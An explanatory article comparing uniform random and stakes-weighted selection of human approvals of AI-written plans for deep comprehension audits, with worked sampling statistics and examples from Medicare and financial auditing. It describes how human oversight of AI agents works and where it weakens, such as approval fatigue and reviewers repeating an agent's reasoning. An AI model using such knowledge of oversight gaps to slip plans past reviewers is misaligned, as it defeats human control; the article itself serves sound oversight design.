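# Random versus risk-weighted selection of AI plan approvals for deep comprehension audits

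## What a deep comprehension audit is and what selection is for

A deep comprehension audit is a long examination, by independent experts, of whether the person who approved an AI-written plan understood it when approving it. Many organisations that let AI agents do consequential work require human approval before an agent acts on its plan, and the audit tests how well that safeguard works. Each audit takes many hours of scarce expertise, so an organisation can audit only a small share of approvals and needs a rule for choosing them. It can choose uniformly at random, which gives every approval the same chance of an audit, or weight the choice by risk, so that approvals of dangerous, complicated or unusual plans are more likely to be audited.

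In the basic arrangement, an AI system called the planner writes a plan, such as a series of changes to a database or a set of purchases. A person, the reviewer, reads the plan and approves or rejects it. If the reviewer approves it, software agents carry it out. An approval is one plan accepted by one reviewer, and auditors choose which approvals to examine. An approval counts as a comprehension failure if the reviewer did not understand the plan to the required standard at the time, for example because they did not read it, even if the plan was excellent. A reviewer who understood the plan thoroughly but misjudged it has not failed in this sense.

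### Why an approval is weak evidence of understanding

The largest body of data on human approval of AI actions comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, the agent asks the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put users' approval rate for these prompts at 93% in March and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

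A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, an attentive user approves 97 of them. Telling attention from habit requires inserting a command that deserves refusal. Anthropic did this in a study of 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

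These numbers need some discounting because the testers had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. More important here, the prompts concerned single commands, which can arrive by the hundred in a day, not plans. Anthropic also reported that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests, so people evidently engage with plans more. But the rejection rate doesn't measure how well they understand the plans, since a user can reject one because its first line names the wrong goal and never read the rest. Nobody tested whether users understood the 61% of plans they approved.

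Some direct evidence on plans comes from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent drafted a step-by-step plan and then executed it in a simulation, and the experimenters varied how much users took part at each stage. Taking part helped users fix imperfect plans and execution errors, but it did not make their trust better match whether the outcome was right. He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the agent when it was wrong because its plans seemed plausible. The participants were doing everyday tasks with the models of the time, so the result may not apply to specialists reviewing plans in their own field.

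Specialists, too, can repeat an AI's reasoning without crediting it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts an AI coding agent and a realistic statistical problem. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were defensible. But when the analysts had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. This is awkward for auditors, because a "reasons for approving" box on the approval form would probably collect many fluent explanations borrowed from the AI.

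Reviewers also have too much to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the company's non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read all the output of their Claude agents. Skimming is a sensible response to that load, but a skimmed approval looks the same in the records as a careful one.

### How an audit proceeds

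Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, proposed a way to test understanding directly. They designed it for laboratories that build the most advanced AI models, where AI already writes most new code and staff may come to accept research that none of them understands. Each audit covers a "contribution", a meaningful piece of research or development such as a finished experiment or a change to a training recipe. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for it, even if AI did most of it.

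The audit begins without the knowledge of the people concerned. The auditors, who need the technical skill of subject experts, read the specifications, code, experimental results and development history. They search decision records for signs that somebody understood the work at the time. They may use AI to learn the material, but they must become fluent enough to run the examination themselves. They also draw up an agenda of topics with possible follow-up questions.

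Only then do they notify the team. The meeting has to take place within a set period, short enough that the team cannot cram to make up for missing knowledge. If the period ends without a meeting, the audit receives the status "Unable to Assess" and the work goes on hold until one takes place.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last ninety minutes at most. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it as they did, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use software, including AI assistants, to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must say when an answer relies on something they learned after making the contribution. The auditors expect thorough understanding of the design, implementation and process, but only good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results. Contributors do not have to explain the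 inner causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field knows.

Much of what an audit reveals comes from follow-up questions. In a fictional example from Bodkin and colleagues, a team's system runs many experiments and automatically promotes the best-scoring model to a queue used by other teams. The team lead describes the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the lead replies that the system would exclude it. A colleague then opens the code and finds that the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an aborted run could outrank a finished one. Nobody present knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails the audit, although its automated tests were passing and every code change had been reviewed.

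The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. They give a conditional pass when there is a gap in a noncritical part, and they set a deadline for closing it. One critical gap or a general pattern of weak answers about something central is enough for a failure. The grade measures understanding, not the quality of the work. In a second fictional case, an engineer handles an odd benchmark result with an unsound method but still passes, because the engineer can say what happened, what the possible causes were and which questions remain open.

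After a failed audit, the laboratory must pause any release that depends on the contribution, including internal use, until the team has fixed the gap and the auditors have verified the fix. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause normally stays in force during the appeal. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and must roll back affected releases. Individuals face no discipline, and the result must not count against them in performance reviews.

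For a pilot of 22 audits, Bodkin and colleagues estimate about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of laboratory staff time, excluding onboarding and arranging access. Two auditors would work full time for three months and complete about two audits a week. That comes to roughly 45 auditor hours per audit, including some general monitoring of the organisation's work. No laboratory has yet run such a pilot, so nobody knows whether two auditors would fail the same people. The pilot's designers call their own grading rubrics immature, and one of their targets is that auditors who grade separately agree on at least 90% of their ratings.

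### From research contributions to plan approvals

Most of the procedure transfers to plan approvals with little change. Auditors can prepare unannounced, give short notice, question the reviewer aloud without AI help, and ask what the reviewer understood at the moment of approval. The exemption for model internals also transfers, so a reviewer should be able to explain what the plan does, what it relies on and how it could go wrong, but need not explain why the planner's neural network produced it.

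Bodkin and colleagues ask that at least one team member be able to answer each important question, which suits collaborative research. A plan approval has one reviewer, so the standard of responsibility has to change. Any gap in understanding can be traced to that person, which will make it harder to keep the process blameless, whatever the policy on discipline.

Memory is a second difficulty. A research team may live with a contribution for weeks, whereas a reviewer may spend ten minutes on a routine plan and approve dozens more before being audited. An auditor could mistake forgetting for a failure to understand the plan. This is a reason to examine people within days of the approval and to let them consult the plan. Many plans are smaller than a research contribution, so auditing one may take fewer than 45 hours, but there are no measurements.

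### Four purposes of selection

A selection rule assigns every approval an audit probability, the chance that auditors will examine it. A random draw then picks the approvals to audit. An organisation may want four things from a selection rule, and no single rule is best for all four.

An organisation may want to measure what fraction of all its approvals are comprehension failures and whether that fraction is growing. To do this, it needs the audited approvals to represent the ones nobody examined. Auditors who choose approvals they expect to be failures will find a higher failure rate than the organisation really has. They can correct for this only if they know each approval's probability of being audited and none of those probabilities is zero. For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues want some audits to come from random or stratified sampling, and want these reported separately from audits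 chosen because of risk factors.

A different aim is to find failures so that the organisation can repair them, by having someone else review the plan or by training the reviewer. A representative sample is wasteful for this aim, because most of the approvals in it have nothing wrong with them or little at stake. An organisation with this aim would rather use any clue it has about where failures are, and would value finding one failure on a plan that could wreck a production system as much as finding many on trivial plans.

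Deterrence affects approvals that the auditors never examine. A reviewer who may have to explain a plan next week has a reason to read it today. Bodkin and colleagues expect this effect and cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. They treat deterrence as a secondary benefit, but it could be the largest, since a few dozen audits can directly repair only a few dozen approvals, while the prospect of an audit applies to all approvals. Deterrence depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is that the plan on the screen will be audited, and on the consequences of failing. In a scheme without discipline, those consequences are the pause, the remedial work and the discomfort of having no answer.

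Finally, audits can teach an organisation which approvals tend to fail. Failures might be more common when plans are long, when reviewers are tired, or when a plan falls outside the reviewer's speciality. To find out, auditors need to examine approvals that look safe as well as ones that look suspicious. If they audit only long plans, they can't learn whether short ones fail just as often. Bodkin and colleagues propose to test their indicators of human attention in this way, against the results of completed audits. The organisation can then use what it learns to improve the risk scores that guide later selection, which helps later audits find failures.

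### Audits before and after execution

The value of finding a failure depends heavily on when the auditors find it. If they examine an approval before the plan is executed, the organisation can hold the plan and, if the reviewer fails, send it to somebody else or drop it, which can prevent a loss. But holding a plan delays it. At the pace that Bodkin and colleagues assume, two auditors need two or three working days for each audit, and some plans cannot wait that long. A hold can also reveal the audit, because a reviewer whose approved plan has not started can guess why and begin to study. An organisation could make holds less revealing by also delaying some plans that are not being audited, but this would hold up more work.

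An audit after execution cannot prevent the loss from the plan it examines, but it can limit further losses, for instance by stopping later plans that build on the first or by prompting a fresh look at the same reviewer's pending approvals. It serves about as well as an earlier audit for measuring, deterring and learning, except that everyone now knows how the plan turned out. A reviewer can claim to have understood at approval what they only learned from the outcome, and auditors may judge the same answers more harshly after a disaster. The audits of research contributions fall between the two cases, since the work already exists when the auditors arrive but the pause can still stop releases that depend on it.

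### An example with numbers

We can compare selection rules by arithmetic using an invented organisation. In one quarter, its 25 reviewers each approve 40 plans, for a total of 1,000, and its auditors can do 40 deep audits. At 45 hours each, those audits take about 1,800 hours, or the full-time work of roughly four people. Auditing every approval would take about 90 auditors to check the work of 25 reviewers.

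The plans fall into three classes. Stakes are the loss, in arbitrary units, that could follow if the reviewer misses that a plan is bad.

| Class of plan | Approvals | Stakes per plan | True failure rate | Comprehension failures | Stakes resting on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 50 | 100 | 20% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 250 | 10 | 10% | 25 | 250 |
| Routine | 700 | 1 | 5% | 35 | 35 |
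| All | 1,000 | | 7% | 70 | 1,285 |

Half of the 70 failures concern routine plans and put very little at risk. The ten failures on high-stakes plans account for more than three quarters of the exposure. The total of 1,285 is not a forecast of losses, because many of the plans that reviewers failed to understand will be good.

The failure rates are assumed. They rise with stakes here on the assumption that high-stakes plans are often harder to follow, but the order could be reversed in an organisation whose reviewers slow down when a plan looks dangerous. The organisation in the example does not know the rates and can learn them only from its audits. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example also assumes that every audit reaches the correct verdict, which no one can promise for a procedure that has not been piloted.

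Each of the thousand approvals is selected independently, with its own probability of being audited. The selection rule sets these probabilities so that they add up to 40, which makes 40 the expected number of audits, not a fixed quota. If every approval has a 4% chance, the standard deviation is about six, so a quarter with 30 or 50 audits would not be unusual. The auditors therefore need some spare time for quarters with more audits than expected. The benefit of independent selection is that a reviewer who hears that a colleague's approval was selected learns nothing about the chances of his or her own.

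## Uniform random selection: what it measures and what it misses

Uniform random selection gives every approval the same probability of being audited. In the invented organisation, a computer could give each of the 1,000 approvals a random number between 0 and 1, and auditors would examine those below 0.04. They could also wait until the end of the quarter and draw exactly 40 approvals from the complete list, with every possible set of 40 equally likely. Statisticians call this simple random sampling. It also gives each approval a 4% chance and keeps the workload fixed, but a reviewer might have to explain a plan approved three months earlier.

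People often use "random" for choices that are merely haphazard. An auditor who scrolls through the approval log and picks 40 entries without any conscious pattern has chosen haphazardly. Entries with striking titles, or in the auditor's own field, probably had a better chance of being picked, and nobody can work out how much better. Financial auditors choose records this way too, and some experts have advised them to make up for the bias by taking samples up to twice as large. A larger sample is a poor remedy for bias, because an auditor who favours long plans will favour them in 80 picks as much as in 40. Hall, Herron and colleagues examined the advice in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size* (2001) by having 142 participants pick haphazard samples from two populations. They recommended random selection for critical applications and urged standard-setting bodies to reconsider when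 they accept haphazard samples.

Fixed rotation, such as auditing every 25th approval, gives each approval a 4% chance of selection if the auditors choose the starting point at random, but the selections depend on each other. Suppose the planner produces 25 plans every night in the same order, with a database migration always in tenth place. Depending on the starting point, the auditors will examine either every migration in the quarter or none of them. Reviewers can also work out the pattern, and then they know after each audit that the next 24 approvals won't be audited.

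### A failure rate without a model of risk

Suppose that F of an organisation's N approvals are comprehension failures, so the true failure rate is F/N. If every approval has the same probability p of being audited, the auditors will on average complete pN audits and find pF failures, and pF divided by pN is F/N. The failure rate in any one sample will usually be too high or too low. But for a given number of audits, every set of approvals of that size is equally likely to be drawn, so the errors average to zero across all possible sets. This makes the sample rate an unbiased estimate of the true rate.

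This calculation does not depend on why reviewers fail to understand plans. The average is still F/N even if failures cluster in long plans, on Friday afternoons or with two careless reviewers. This matters most at the start of an audit programme, when an organisation has ideas about where its failures are but no results to test them against.

Auditors can still bias the estimate after the draw by dropping cases. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors drop a contribution during preparation if they see good evidence that people understood it or conclude that the risk is low, and the auditors explain the decision in a screening report. However, auditors must schedule every contribution selected under a random or stratified sampling policy. If they dropped the cases that looked well understood, the remaining sample would contain too many failures. Reviewers who leave the company before their audit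 cause a similar problem, and the organisation should report those cases separately instead of quietly drawing replacements.

### The chance of finding at least one failure

At first an organisation may only want to know whether comprehension failures happen at all. If the failure rate is f, the reviewer of a randomly chosen approval understood the plan with probability 1 − f. The chance that n audits in a row find no failure is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one is:

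1 − (1 − f)^n

To get a detection probability d, the organisation needs n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f) audits, rounded up. Bodkin and colleagues calculated the following numbers of audits.

| Chance of finding at least one failure | If 5% of approvals are failures | If 10% are | If 25% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 45 | 22 | 9 |
| 99% | 90 | 44 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues worry mainly about a systematic loss of understanding across a laboratory. A small programme is enough to detect this, since 17 audits a quarter will almost certainly reveal a failure rate of 25%. Rare failures are much harder to detect. If the failure rate is 1%, a 90% chance of detecting a failure takes 230 audits under the formula, which the invented organisation would need almost six quarters to complete. Bodkin and colleagues accept that auditors need risk cues to find problems early when the failure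 rate is low.

They also assume that failures are independent, though the formula hardly needs this for a uniform draw from an existing list of approvals, because the draw supplies the randomness. The chance of drawing a failure is the same whether ten failures come from one reviewer or from ten. Independence matters if the auditors save time by drawing a reviewer and examining several of that person's approvals, since the results will tend to agree and ten such audits provide less information than ten separate draws. A further assumption is that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they miss one in five, a true rate of 10% looks like 8%, and a 90% chance of detecting at least one failure takes 28 audits.

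Finding at least one failure is a poor warning sign once failures are fairly common. Forty audits will find one 87% of the time at a failure rate of 5%, and 99% of the time at 10%. An organisation has to count failures, because if it reacts only to their presence, it will react in nearly every quarter and will not notice if the rate doubles.

### What forty clean audits rule out

Suppose that all 40 audits end in a pass. The estimated failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be well above that. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, we set the chance of a clean run equal to 5% and solve for f:

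(1 − f)^40 = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

If the true rate were above 7.2%, forty audits would all come back clean less than 5% of the time. The organisation can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 7% of its approvals are failures. In the example, that limit allows up to 72 failures, and the organisation has 70.

This upper bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this approximation to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications, if the series includes more than 30 patients. For 40 audits without a failure, the bound is 7.5%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 audits without a failure.

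### Four failures in forty

If 4 of the 40 audits end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 10%. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 40), or 4.7 percentage points, and the textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 0.7% to 19.3%. This method relies on a normal approximation that works badly in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested it on simulated benchmark results for language models. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If none of the audits ends in failure, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero.

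Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval includes every failure rate that is consistent with the observed count, given the standard error that rate would imply. For 4 failures in 40, it runs from 4% to 23%. That corresponds to between 40 and 230 failures among the organisation's 1,000 approvals, which is a wide range for 1,800 hours of work.

Changes over time are even harder to measure. If 8 of 40 audits fail in the next quarter, the estimate doubles to 20%, but an organisation with a steady failure rate of 15% would see a gap at least that large between quarters about 25% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 10% to 20% with a conventional significance test, it would need about 200 audits per quarter, five times its budget. Pooling a year of results gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate (16 failures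 in 160 audits give an interval of 6% to 16%) but does not show when the rate changed.

Forty audits a quarter are too few to estimate failure rates for individual reviewers. Spread over 25 reviewers, they average 1.6 each, and in a typical quarter about five reviewers have none. If a reviewer passes two audits, the 95% upper confidence bound on that person's failure rate is still 78%. Auditing all 40 of one reviewer's approvals would use the whole quarterly budget. A failed audit is a good reason to have someone else look at that plan, but a ranking of reviewers by their audit results would mostly reflect chance.

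### What the uniform draw misses

In the example, the auditors find an average of 2.8 failures per quarter. Most of their work goes to routine plans, because most approvals are routine.

| Class of plan | Approvals | Average audits | Average failures found | Chance of finding no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 50 | 2 | 0.4 | 66% |
| Medium | 250 | 10 | 1.0 | 36% |
| Routine | 700 | 28 | 1.4 | 24% |
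| All | 1,000 | 40 | 2.8 | 6% |

On average, only two of the 50 high-stakes approvals get an audit. The chance that none does in a given quarter is 0.96^50, or 13%, so this will happen about once every two years. In two quarters out of three, the auditors find none of the ten high-stakes failures, which account for most of the exposure.

The uniform draw is therefore much worse at measuring exposure than at counting failures. To estimate the total stakes of all failures, the organisation would add up the stakes of the failures it found and multiply by 25, because it audits one approval in 25. A single high-stakes failure adds 2,500 to the estimate, when the true total is 1,285. In quarters when the auditors find no high-stakes failure, the estimate averages 285. The estimate is still unbiased, since these errors cancel in the long run, but its standard deviation is about 1,570, which is larger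 than the true total, so a single quarter's figure would be of little use.

### Stratified random sampling

Random selection can also spread audits unevenly across an organisation. If the 25 reviewers work in five teams with 200 approvals each, a team will have eight audits on average but could easily have four or twelve. Stratified random sampling prevents this by dividing the approvals into groups, here the teams, and drawing at random within each. With exactly eight audits per team, every approval still has a 4% chance of being audited. If the teams differed in size and the auditors still took eight from each, approvals in small teams would be more likely to be audited, and the organisation would have to weight each team's failure rate by its share of all approvals to estimate the overall rate.

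Auditors can also stratify by reviewer. They could draw one approval from each of the 25 reviewers, then choose 15 reviewers at random and draw a second approval from each. Every approval again has a 4% chance of being audited, and every reviewer is audited at least once a quarter. However, a reviewer who has already had two audits knows there will be no third that quarter.

Stratifying mainly improves coverage. Even if half of all approvals came from teams with a failure rate of 2% and half from teams with a rate of 12%, stratifying by team would reduce the variance of the overall estimate by only about 4%. It also wouldn't direct more attention to dangerous plans, since a team's riskiest approval would be no more likely to get an audit than its most trivial one. The auditors could stratify by stakes to guarantee that two of the 50 high-stakes approvals get an audit, but guaranteeing more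 than two would be risk weighting.

### Medicare's random sample of claims

Since 1996, the US government has used random sampling to measure errors in Medicare, its health insurance programme mainly for older people. (The US tax authority runs random research audits for a similar purpose.) Until 2002, the health department's inspectors used samples of about 6,000 claims, which gave a national error rate but no usable rates for particular contractors or types of service. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, then took over and used larger samples. Its current programme, Comprehensive Error Rate Testing, draws a stratified random sample of about 37,500 claims for each reporting period. An independent contractor checks them against medical records and Medicare's rules on coverage, coding and billing.

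Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026) reports that the latest improper payment rate is 7.32% of payments, or $33.96 billion, for claims submitted between July 2024 and June 2025. CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) gives the previous year's rate as 6.55%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.9% to 7.2%. If the new estimate has a similar margin of error, chance might explain the rise, even with a sample about 900 times the size of the invented organisation's. One reason for this uncertainty is that CMS measures the share of money paid in error, not the share of claims, and claims vary greatly in size. An organisation that used uniform sampling to measure exposure would have the same difficulty.

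Small groups remain a problem at this scale. For Wyoming, where reviewers examined 76 claims, CMS estimated an error rate of 18.5% with an interval from −7% to 44%, although an error rate can't be negative. In North Carolina, reviewers found no errors in 51 home health and hospice claims, and CMS gave the interval as 0% to 0%. The rule of three would put the upper limit at roughly 6%. Both faults, which Bowyer and colleagues described, appear here in the official statistics of a programme that pays out $440 billion a year.

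The measured error rate also depends on what counts as an error. If a provider does not send the records that support a claim, CMS counts the payment as improper, and missing or insufficient documentation accounted for 65% of improper payments in the 2025 figures. CMS warns that its rate is not a fraud rate. Comprehension auditors will face a similar choice when a reviewer can't remember a plan. Counting every such case as a failure could shift the rate by more than the sampling error.

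Medicare's sample is not uniform. CMS gives some categories their own strata based on providers' profile scores, to reach enough providers who are likely to bill improperly, and uses weights to correct the national rate. But it keeps measurement separate from the pursuit of suspicious claims. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes how other contractors carry out targeted audits to recover money and investigate possible fraud.

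### Expert time spent on sound approvals

The main objection to uniform selection is that it wastes scarce expertise. In the example, about 37 of the 40 audits examine reviewers who understood their plans, and the auditors spend about 640 hours for each failure they find.

Its defenders reply that auditors need to count clean audits to estimate the failure rate. Three failures could mean a failure rate of 3% or 60%, depending on how many approvals the auditors examined and how they chose them. Regulators of financial audits have faced the same problem. Whitehouse (2015) reported in Compliance Week that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of US audit firms, was considering whether to select some audits for inspection at random. Its chairman, James Doty, asked whether this would support better inferences about how widespread deficiencies were.

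This reply is right about why clean audits have value, but how much value they have depends on what the organisation would do with the failure rate. Forty audits can distinguish an organisation where reviewers rarely fail from one where half of them no longer read the plans. If 20 of the 40 audits failed, the interval would run from 35% to 65%, which is precise enough to act on. But 40 audits cannot settle whether the rate is 5% or 15%, so they help little with a decision that depends on that difference.

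The reply is also a better argument for some random audits than for making every audit random. Two failures in 20 audits give an interval of 3% to 30%, and four failures in 40 give 4% to 23%. The extra 20 audits take about 900 hours and narrow the interval by eight percentage points. An organisation with good clues about which high-stakes approvals are failures would probably do more good by spending those hours on auditing those approvals.

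## Weighting by stakes

An organisation can direct its audits towards dangerous plans by making each approval's audit probability rise with its stakes, the loss that could follow if the reviewer misses that the plan is bad. To express stakes as a number, the organisation has to estimate how many people or systems a bad plan would affect (its reach), how much each would lose, and how much of the loss it could undo (its reversibility):

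stakes = number affected × loss for each × share that nobody can recover + cost of recovering the rest

Suppose a plan changes the prices in an online shop, and an error would undercharge 10,000 customers by $8 each. If the shop delivers the goods before anyone notices, the stakes are $80,000. If it can cancel three quarters of the orders in time, with $5,000 worth of staff time, the stakes are $25,000.

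The word "could" needs a limit, because almost any plan that touches a live system could conceivably ruin the company. One workable limit is the worst mistake that the organisation expects a competent reviewer to catch. The organisation also has to decide how a death or a leak of medical records compares with a loss of money. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) reflects a related judgement in its deadlines for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents. The deadlines are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A breach has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because it can spread while the authorities wait, so the deadlines seem to depend on reach and reversibility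 as well as severity.

The expected loss from poor understanding is f × b × s, where f is the chance that the reviewer did not understand the plan, b is the chance that a misunderstood plan is bad in a way the reviewer should have caught, and s is the stakes. A high-stakes plan can have a lower f than a low-stakes one, because a reviewer may read a payroll migration three times but approve a change to a log file in four seconds. Weighting by stakes alone ignores f and b, which is reasonable if the organisation knows nothing about them or if they vary much less than stakes do.

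### The argument for weighting

The case for weighting is that audits are scarce, potential losses differ greatly between plans, and an audit prevents more loss when more is at stake.

The best data on how unequal the losses are come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used Claude to rate the risk of 998,481 actions by AI agents from 1 to 10. The vast majority were low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. These ratings were made by an AI and cover single actions, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions were tests. Still, it would be surprising if plans were much more equal in risk than the actions they consist of. Bodkin and colleagues point out that in AI research, a flaw can become expensive once it gets into a trained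 model, because fixing it means retraining the model.

As for scarcity, the invented organisation's 40 audits wouldn't cover its 50 high-stakes approvals even if it ignored everything else.

The loss an audit averts may not be proportional to stakes. If a second reviewer takes over every plan that fails an audit before execution, and has a chance c of stopping it if it is bad, the expected saving from an audit is f × b × c × s. This is proportional to stakes if f, b and c are about the same for all plans, but a second reviewer might, for instance, be less likely to catch the error in a huge plan than in a small one.

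After execution, a plan's stakes may no longer indicate how much loss an audit can prevent. An audit can't bring back confidential files that a plan has sent to the wrong customers, but it can still prevent nearly all of the loss from a security hole that nobody has exploited yet. An organisation that audits after execution should therefore weight each approval by the loss it could still prevent. Irreversibility makes an approval more important to audit before execution but less important to audit afterwards. If an organisation uses the same stakes score before and after execution, many of its later audits will go to plans whose harm it can no longer prevent.

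If the only aim of auditing before execution is to avert loss, the organisation should go beyond weighting and use all 40 audits on high-stakes approvals, since each one reveals 20 units of exposure on average, compared with 1 unit for a medium plan and 0.05 for a routine one. It would find eight failures with a total exposure of 800 units. But the other 950 approvals would then have no chance of an audit. The organisation could not measure its overall failure rate, its reviewers would soon learn which plans nobody checks, and a dangerous plan with a low rating would never be audited. Making audit probabilities proportional to stakes avoids these problems, but the audits would find less than 800 units of exposure.

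### Sampling in proportion to size

Financial auditors have long sampled this way. In monetary unit sampling, the auditor treats an account as a series of single dollars, selects some of them, and examines the invoice each one belongs to. Every dollar has the same chance of selection, so a $10,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be chosen as a $100 one. *Audit sampling*, a guide from the accountants' professional body ACCA, lists monetary unit sampling among the five principal methods in the international auditing standard on sampling.

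To apply the method to plans, we lay the stakes of all 1,000 approvals end to end in a row that is 50 × 100 + 250 × 10 + 700 × 1 = 8,200 units long. Dividing by 40 audits gives a selection interval of 205 units. The auditors pick a random starting point within the first 205 units, say unit 130, and then take units 130, 335, 540 and so on to the end of the row. A high-stakes plan covers 100 units, so its chance of selection is 100/205, or 48.8%. The auditors could instead draw independently for each approval with probability s/205. This gives the same audit probabilities and avoids the patterns that a fixed interval can produce, so the figures below assume independent draws.

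| Class of plan | Audit probability | Average audits | Average failures found | Stakes resting on failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 48.8% | 24.4 | 4.9 | 488 |
| Medium | 4.9% | 12.2 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Routine | 0.49% | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All | | 40 | 6.3 | 500 |

Uniform selection finds 2.8 failures with 51 units at stake. For the same work, weighting by stakes finds more than twice as many failures, with almost ten times as much at stake. It also cuts the chance of missing all ten high-stakes failures from 66% to about 0.1%. If one misunderstood plan in ten is bad, and a second reviewer would stop eight in ten of the bad ones, holding the plans that fail the audit averts about 40 units of loss per quarter under weighted selection, compared with 4 under uniform selection.

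Part of this advantage comes from the assumption that failures are most common on high-stakes plans. Suppose instead that reviewers concentrate more when a plan looks dangerous, and that the failure rates are 5% for high-stakes plans, 10% for medium ones and 20% for routine ones. Weighting by stakes then finds only 3.1 failures, against 6.7 under uniform selection, but it still finds about five times as much exposure (135 units against 26). Weighting can still be the better choice when the assumption about where failures occur is quite wrong, because stakes vary by a factor of 100 and failure rates by only a factor of four.

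The analogy with accounting is imperfect because an invoice has a recorded value, while somebody has to estimate the stakes of a plan. Auditors use the recorded value because it limits the possible error. Even if a $500 invoice is entirely fictitious, it overstates the account by no more than $500. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes the same approach in elections, where auditors can select batches of ballots in proportion to the largest error each could contain. The approach suits populations in which most errors are zero or small but a few can be large. It fails if the recorded value is too low. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a guide for users of audit software, says that the method works best when overstatements are more likely than understatements and no item has a value of zero. Auditors can never select an item recorded at zero, and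 the same would be true of a plan whose stakes somebody has rated at zero.

### Correcting for unequal probabilities

After weighting by stakes, auditors cannot get the failure rate by dividing failures by audits. In the example, they would expect 6.3 failures in 40 audits, or 16%, when the true rate is 7%, because more than half of their audits concern the high-stakes plans that reviewers understand least.

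They can correct for this with inverse-probability weighting, in which each audited case counts as one divided by its audit probability. Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, traces the idea to Hansen and Hurwitz in 1943 and its general form to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the number of failures is:

estimated failures = sum of 1/p over all failures found

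where p is the audit probability of the approval in question. A failure with an audit probability of p enters the sum with probability p and then counts as 1/p, so on average it contributes exactly 1. This is true of every failure in the organisation, so the estimate is unbiased, provided that no audit probability is zero.

In the example, a high-stakes failure counts as 2.05 failures, a medium one as 20.5 and a routine one as 205. In five quarters out of six, the auditors find no routine failures, and the estimated failure rate averages 3.5%, half the true rate. In the others, they usually find one, which adds 20.5 percentage points, and the estimate averages about 26%. These errors cancel in the long run, but the estimate's standard deviation is 8.7 percentage points, compared with 4.1 under uniform selection. Forty audits weighted by stakes therefore measure the failure rate about as precisely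 as nine uniform ones.

For measuring exposure, however, risk-weighted selection is more precise than uniform selection. Each failure found adds its stakes, s, divided by its audit probability, s/205, so every failure adds 205 units regardless of its class. The auditors only have to count the failures they find and multiply by 205. For a true total of 1,285 units, the standard deviation of this estimate is about 400, compared with 1,570 under uniform selection, so one quarter's figure is still rough but of some use.

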